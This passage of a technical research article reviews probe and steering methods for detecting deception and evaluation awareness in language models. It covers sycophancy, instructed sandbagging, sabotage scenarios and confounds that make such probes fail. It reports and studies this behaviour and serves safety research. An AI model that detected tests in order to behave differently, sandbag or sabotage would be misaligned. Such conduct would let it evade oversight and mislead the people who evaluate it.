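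High variance is therefore a poor indicator of which components represent deception across settings. The amount by which a component's variance exceeds its variance in a background dataset could be a better indicator, but Yoo and Skapars had no background dataset to test this. The existing PCA work on deception doesn't test it either. *When Thinking LLMs Lie* (2025) compares a template that makes the model a liar with a baseline template, so it has the same confounds as the instruction pairs. Contrastive covariance steering improved scores on TruthfulQA, which doesn't test for deception.

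### When deception is rare

When half the replies are deceptive, the foreground gains 0.25δδᵀ. At p = 0.01, it gains 0.0099δδᵀ, about 25 times less.

With the shift of 4 from the earlier worked example, the foreground variance on the deception axis would fall from 5 to 1.16. Any topic whose variance is 20% higher in the foreground than in the background would then have a higher variance ratio than deception.

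Sampling error makes this worse. If the researcher has reduced the activations to 50 dimensions without losing the signal, the random matrix theory used earlier implies that the deception axis begins to stand out from noise at about 80 prompts per dataset when p = 0.5. When p = 0.01, it takes about 4,700 prompts per dataset, even with a perfectly matched background.

Those 4,700 foreground replies would include about 47 deceptive ones. If someone could label them, a difference of means would have a cosine of about 0.97 with the true direction, assuming that the noise is the same in all 50 dimensions and that the deceptive replies differ from the others in no other way. A contrastive direction from the same data would barely begin to align with the true direction. Avoiding labels is therefore least useful when deception is rare, since checking a few dozen suspicious replies by hand would probably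 give a better direction.

Researchers can choose scenarios that provoke deception more often. In the sycophancy test by Ying and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B changed its answer to please the user 8.5% of the time. With the same invented shift of 4 and 400 prompts in each dataset, this rate would give an estimated variance ratio of about 3.2, barely above the 2.9 expected by chance. Scenarios in which the model deceives about half the time would work much better, but stronger pressure may also change the kind of deception. Selecting replies that look deceptive would also raise p, the share of deceptive replies, but it requires the labels the method was meant to avoid.

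## Can a background contrast separate evaluation awareness from prompt format?

Test prompts are much easier to collect than deceptive replies. Public benchmarks contain thousands of them, and logs of real chats supply ordinary requests for comparison. But benchmark questions usually follow a fixed layout, often with lettered answers, and real requests rarely do. A direction that separates benchmark questions from real requests may therefore track layout, wording or topic, whether or not the model recognises a test.

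### The usual recipe

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, describe the method that most later studies follow. They used about 200 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?", each with two lettered answers. They ran Llama 3.3 70B on each question twice, once with the answer that implies a test filled in and once with the other answer. At each layer, they averaged the activations for each version and subtracted one mean from the other.

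They then tested the directions on 400 new prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half test-like and half real requests. They scored each prompt by averaging its projection over all its tokens. At the best layer, the AUROC was 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions and 0.584 for prompt length alone.

Other researchers who used the recipe disagree on whether larger models are more aware of tests. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, concluded from 15 models that awareness rises with size. They left out the Qwen family, which did not follow the trend. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, found no steady rise across 11 models. In Gemma 2, the AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion.

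### Thirty-six framings of the same tasks

In August 2026, a larger experiment showed that the wording of the prompts could produce either trend. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six framings that announce an evaluation and six that describe ordinary use, and placed each around the same task text. Pairing every evaluation framing with every deployment framing gave 36 difference-of-means directions per model. Noël scored each direction with a commonly used measure, the distance of the AUROC from 0.5 at the best layer.

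The table shows three of the 36 pairs for four sizes of Qwen 2.5. All three use the same evaluation framing, which tells the model that an oversight team is monitoring a trial.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent midway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A service answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
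| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Of the correlations for the 36 pairs, 21 were positive and 15 negative, and those from Chaudhary and colleagues and from Manek both fall within the range. A correlation over four models could easily be noise, so Noël split the scoring prompts into halves and computed each pair's trend on both. The trends in the two halves correlated at 0.78, so they depend mostly on the framing and not on which prompts were in the scoring set. Two newer families, Qwen3 and OLMo 2, also had correlations of both signs, although 67% and 83% were positive. Scores may therefore tend to rise with model size, but a single framing is poor evidence for this.

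Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Much of the rest came from models responding differently to different framings, so that a model could rank first under one framing and last under another. Scoring more prompts can't fix this. Noël estimates that ranking models reliably would require about nine framings, and only if the models really differ as much as the published scores suggest. The share of variance due to the model was larger in newer families, at 3.2% in Qwen3 and 13.1% in OLMo 2, so the 0.8% figure doesn't hold for every family.

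The directions also depended on the framing. When Noël built a direction twice from the same pair of framings, using different tasks, the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.37, though some of those pairs had one framing in common. Noël's variance shares imply a cosine similarity of only about 0.27 for directions that share no framing.

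### A control direction with no information about evaluation

Some of the published scores may not reflect evaluation awareness at all. To check, Noël took the question pairs that Manek had released and kept every step of the recipe except the one that gives the direction its meaning. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations for the two answers to question i, the control direction is

(1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

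where each sᵢ is +1 or −1 at random. About half the differences now point the wrong way, so whatever distinguishes the answers largely cancels.

These control directions reached 70 to 116% of the scores Manek published for four Qwen 2.5 models. For the 7B model, the published score is 0.190, and the controls averaged 0.220 with the instruction in the system message and 0.203 with it in the user's message. No model scored two standard deviations above its control in both layouts.

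A meaningless direction can score this well because the two halves of the scoring set differ in many ways. A classifier that only counts words separates them with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "would" are typical of the test-like half, and "write" and "message" are typical of the real requests. Almost any direction picks up some of these differences, and Noël measured an average AUROC of about 0.60 for random directions at a single layer. Choosing the best of 24 to 36 layers, and counting an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, raises the score further.

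A score of this size is therefore weak evidence of evaluation awareness, though the models may still have it. The trend that Chaudhary and colleagues reported held up better. It changed only from 0.60 to 0.56 when Noël corrected it for the choice of layer, although the control with random signs would require running all 15 models again.

The instructions used to find refusal directions have the same problem. Counting words separates the harmful ones from the harmless ones, again with an AUROC of 0.993.

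### Crossing evaluation with format

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, March 2026) tested format directly by crossing it with context, which gives four groups of prompts. Devbunova trained logistic probes on Llama 3.1 8B. The standard probe was trained on the usual contrast between benchmark questions and casual requests, matched for length, and the crossed probe was trained on all four groups. The table shows the share of each group that the probes classified as evaluation.

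| Context and format | Source | Standard probe | Crossed probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark | Three standard benchmarks | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, casual | Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment, casual | Real ChatGPT requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment, benchmark | Real requests rewritten as test questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe detected benchmark format almost perfectly but was insensitive to context. It still classified nearly all the casual requests as deployment after they were rewritten in an academic tone with the same structure, so it was relying on the rigid template rather than formal language.

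The crossed probe's success is harder to interpret. Both deployment groups come from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations, and both evaluation groups come from published benchmarks, so a probe could succeed by recognising the kind of content. The opening line of a dialogue is also not a test by itself, and Devbunova calls it a proxy. Adding to the doubt, neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as evaluation. Fixing the format confound may therefore have exposed a confound with the source of the data. Removing this second confound would require prompts from several unrelated sources in each of the four groups.

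*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) tested whether 32 open models could identify the evaluations among the crossed prompts. The best AUROC was 0.622. Gemma 2 9B had scored 0.676 on ordinary transcripts but scored 0.508 on the crossed prompts, because it tended to call anything in benchmark format an evaluation.

Nayan and colleagues also report a result that favours an internal representation. When they rewrote prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, Gemma's accuracy under direct questioning fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, but probes trained on the original wording still had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the rewritten prompts. The information was still present in the activations, but the probes could have relied on a difference in subject, because the rewritten prompts still asked about an AI's situation rather than requesting a lecture or an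 email.

### Matched pairs and steering

Matched pairs instead remove the format difference from the training prompts. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used 16 pairs in six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. The prompts in each pair share a task but differ in phrases such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". The mean activation difference at the last token separated honesty-benchmark prompts from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of every model. Random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer.

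Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark and the chats still differ in topic, style and length, but argue that a direction from such closely matched pairs is unlikely to track those differences. In Nemotron 49B, however, with projections averaged over all tokens, a threshold chosen on mathematics and trivia benchmarks gave below-chance accuracy on the honesty benchmark, because the order of the groups had reversed. This result suggests caution, since a direction for evaluation should place every benchmark on the same side of ordinary chat.

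Steering shows that the direction affects what the models write, and this evidence doesn't depend on the scoring prompts. Heidari and colleagues pushed activations towards the evaluation side while the models answered, and had GPT-5.4 rate from 0 to 3 how strongly each answer showed awareness of a test. The average rating started near 0 and rose by up to 0.2 in OLMo 3 32B, 0.7 in OLMo 3 7B and 1.5 in Qwen3 8B.

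But the direction could make a model mention tests simply by representing the topic of testing, just as a direction for dogs makes a model mention dogs without making it believe that one is present. Heidari and colleagues also describe random-direction controls for reading but not for steering. Without steering, a prompt's projection onto the direction hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test (the absolute correlation never exceeded 0.19), and in four of the six models a random direction predicted this at least as well.

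The 16 pairs come from Hua, Qin and colleagues' *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), whose experiment avoids this objection. They trained a model to add type hints, optional labels in Python code, during evaluation but not during deployment. A steering vector then made the model act during evaluation as if it were deployed. Type hints are unrelated to talk about tests, so a change in their use is better evidence that steering altered the model's judgement of its situation. However, the model learned this behaviour from documents written for the experiment, and an ordinary model may represent evaluation differently.

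Nayan and colleagues steered an ordinary model, Llama 3.1 8B, at three layers and compared the results with random vectors. Steering towards deployment lowered the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, steering towards evaluation raised it by the same amount, and random vectors had no such effect. The direction clearly affects the model's behaviour, but it is unclear what it represents, because the result is the opposite of the usual worry that models behave better when they recognise a test.

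A sentence in the prompt often changes a model's behavior more effectively than a steering vector. Nguyen and colleagues instructed Llama 3.3 70B to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with their directions recovered less than 5% of the loss, while a sentence about deployment recovered 83%. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model that produces a marker more often when a prompt looks like an evaluation. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, but telling it that it was deployed had a much weaker effect. A model can be deployed and under evaluation at the same time, which may be one reason Noël's results changed so much with the deployment framing.

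### Real deployment data

For the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used real logs instead of artificial deployment prompts. The logs came from staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The researchers had a language model summarise the task in each log, then ran the same tasks in a simulation where another model played the user and made up the results of commands. They also simulated tasks that gave the tested model an opportunity to sabotage safety research.

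This design separates suspicion of a test caused by the environment from suspicion caused by the task. It varies only the environment by comparing the logs with simulated versions of the same tasks, and only the task by comparing ordinary tasks with sabotage tasks inside the simulation.

Souly and colleagues showed three Claude models a log and a simulated transcript of ordinary tasks and asked which was the evaluation. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. The models recognised the sabotage tasks much more easily, often because the stakes were unusually high. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, a study of open models, likewise reports that awareness depends on how plausible the task is rather than how realistic the scenario looks.

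Matching the format would therefore leave an important cue in place. Format may also matter less in larger models. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked models to explain why a prompt looked like a test. Layout and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons from models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, but only about 60% near 12 billion. (The reasons a model gives may not be the ones that determined its answer.)

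The institute's study tested behaviour, not directions in activations. A model that can't identify a simulation when asked might still represent the difference internally, since probes often outperform the model's own answers. Repeating the study's design on open models would show whether they represent this difference, and would provide much better datasets for a contrastive method than benchmarks and chat logs.

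### Framing as background variation

No published study appears to have used framings as the background for a contrastive method, so the rest of this section is inference. Noël's results suggest why this approach might work and how it could fail.

A difference of means built from evaluation framing i and deployment framing j is a sum of three parts:

dᵢⱼ = c + eᵢ − fⱼ

Here c is the part common to all framings, eᵢ is specific to the evaluation framing and fⱼ to the deployment framing. Noël found that c accounts for 27.3% of the variance in the directions, e for 39.9% and f for 31.5%. If a model has a general representation of being tested, c should contain it.

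Averaging over framings is the simplest way to isolate c, because the parts specific to each framing partly cancel. Given the variance shares, a direction from one pair of framings has a cosine of about 0.52 with c. Averaging over all six framings of each kind would raise the cosine to about 0.83, and averaging over 20 of each would raise it to about 0.94. Any contrastive method would have to beat this average.

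A background contrast could separate the two by using the way framings vary. The foreground would be the activations from all the prompts, half with evaluation framings and half with deployment framings. The background would be the same activations after centring each half on its own mean, which leaves only the variation from framing and task. As with the common-centre repair described earlier, γ = 1 gives the averaged difference of means and the variance ratio gives Fisher's discriminant, so an improvement would require the ratio or a larger γ.

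Suppose evaluation adds 2 on one axis, where framings have a variance of 1, and framings also vary in formality on a second axis, with a variance of 9. With six framings of each kind, the two averages would typically differ in formality by about 1.7 by chance. The difference between the averages is then (2, 1.7), which has a cosine of 0.76 with the evaluation axis. Contrastive PCA with γ = 2 raises the cosine to 0.99, and the variance ratio does about as well, because both give less weight to an axis on which framings are known to vary.

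The background contrast helps only if new framings vary along the same directions as the old ones. A dozen framings would reveal most of these directions if framings differ mostly in formality, length and a few other ways. But if each framing adds its own direction, the known framings provide almost no information about the next one. Researchers could test this by leaving out one framing at a time and measuring how much of its framing-specific component lies in the space spanned by those of the others.

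A background made only of deployment framings would be simpler, but it would miss the variation specific to evaluation framings, which is larger than the variation specific to deployment framings. Including both kinds of framing requires labelling every prompt as evaluation or deployment.

Contrastive PCA would have a clearer advantage when nobody knows which tests a model has recognised. In the institute's sabotage scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it. If an open model recognised the tests at similar rates, those scenarios could serve as a foreground that mixes recognised and unrecognised tests, with ordinary tasks in the same simulation as a background in the same format. The stakes would still vary only in the foreground, so the background would also need high-stakes tasks that give no reason to suspect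 a test.

### Recognition or a shared cue

Even a perfect estimate of c might not represent recognition of a test. In the framings that Noël quotes, the evaluation prompts include a statement that someone is watching, and the deployment prompts include a denial, such as "There is no grader in this loop". All 36 pairs would share a direction for the presence of an observer, or for affirming rather than denying. No choice of γ can separate such a constant confound from evaluation awareness, and adding more framings written in the same way would only make the estimate of the mixture more precise.

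Testing this requires prompts in which talk about tests and actual tests come apart:

| | Mentions testing | Doesn't mention testing |
|---|---|---|
| Test | "This is a monitored trial" | An implausible chance to sabotage an experiment |
| Real use | A teacher wants help writing an exam | An everyday request |

A direction for recognising tests should give higher scores to the top row, at least for prompts that the model recognises, while one for the vocabulary of testing should favour the left column. The prompts should come from several sources and use framings that were not used to find the direction.

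Here, the shuffled-label check described earlier should reassign whole framings rather than single prompts. Twelve framings can be divided into two groups of six in 462 ways, and the real division should perform better than nearly all the others on new framings.

Steering could then test whether the model uses the direction. In a model like the one Hua and colleagues trained, steering against c should remove the type hints from code written during a test. Steering equally hard against a direction built from ordinary conversations about exams should not remove them. If both did, c would probably represent the subject of testing rather than the model's recognition of a test.
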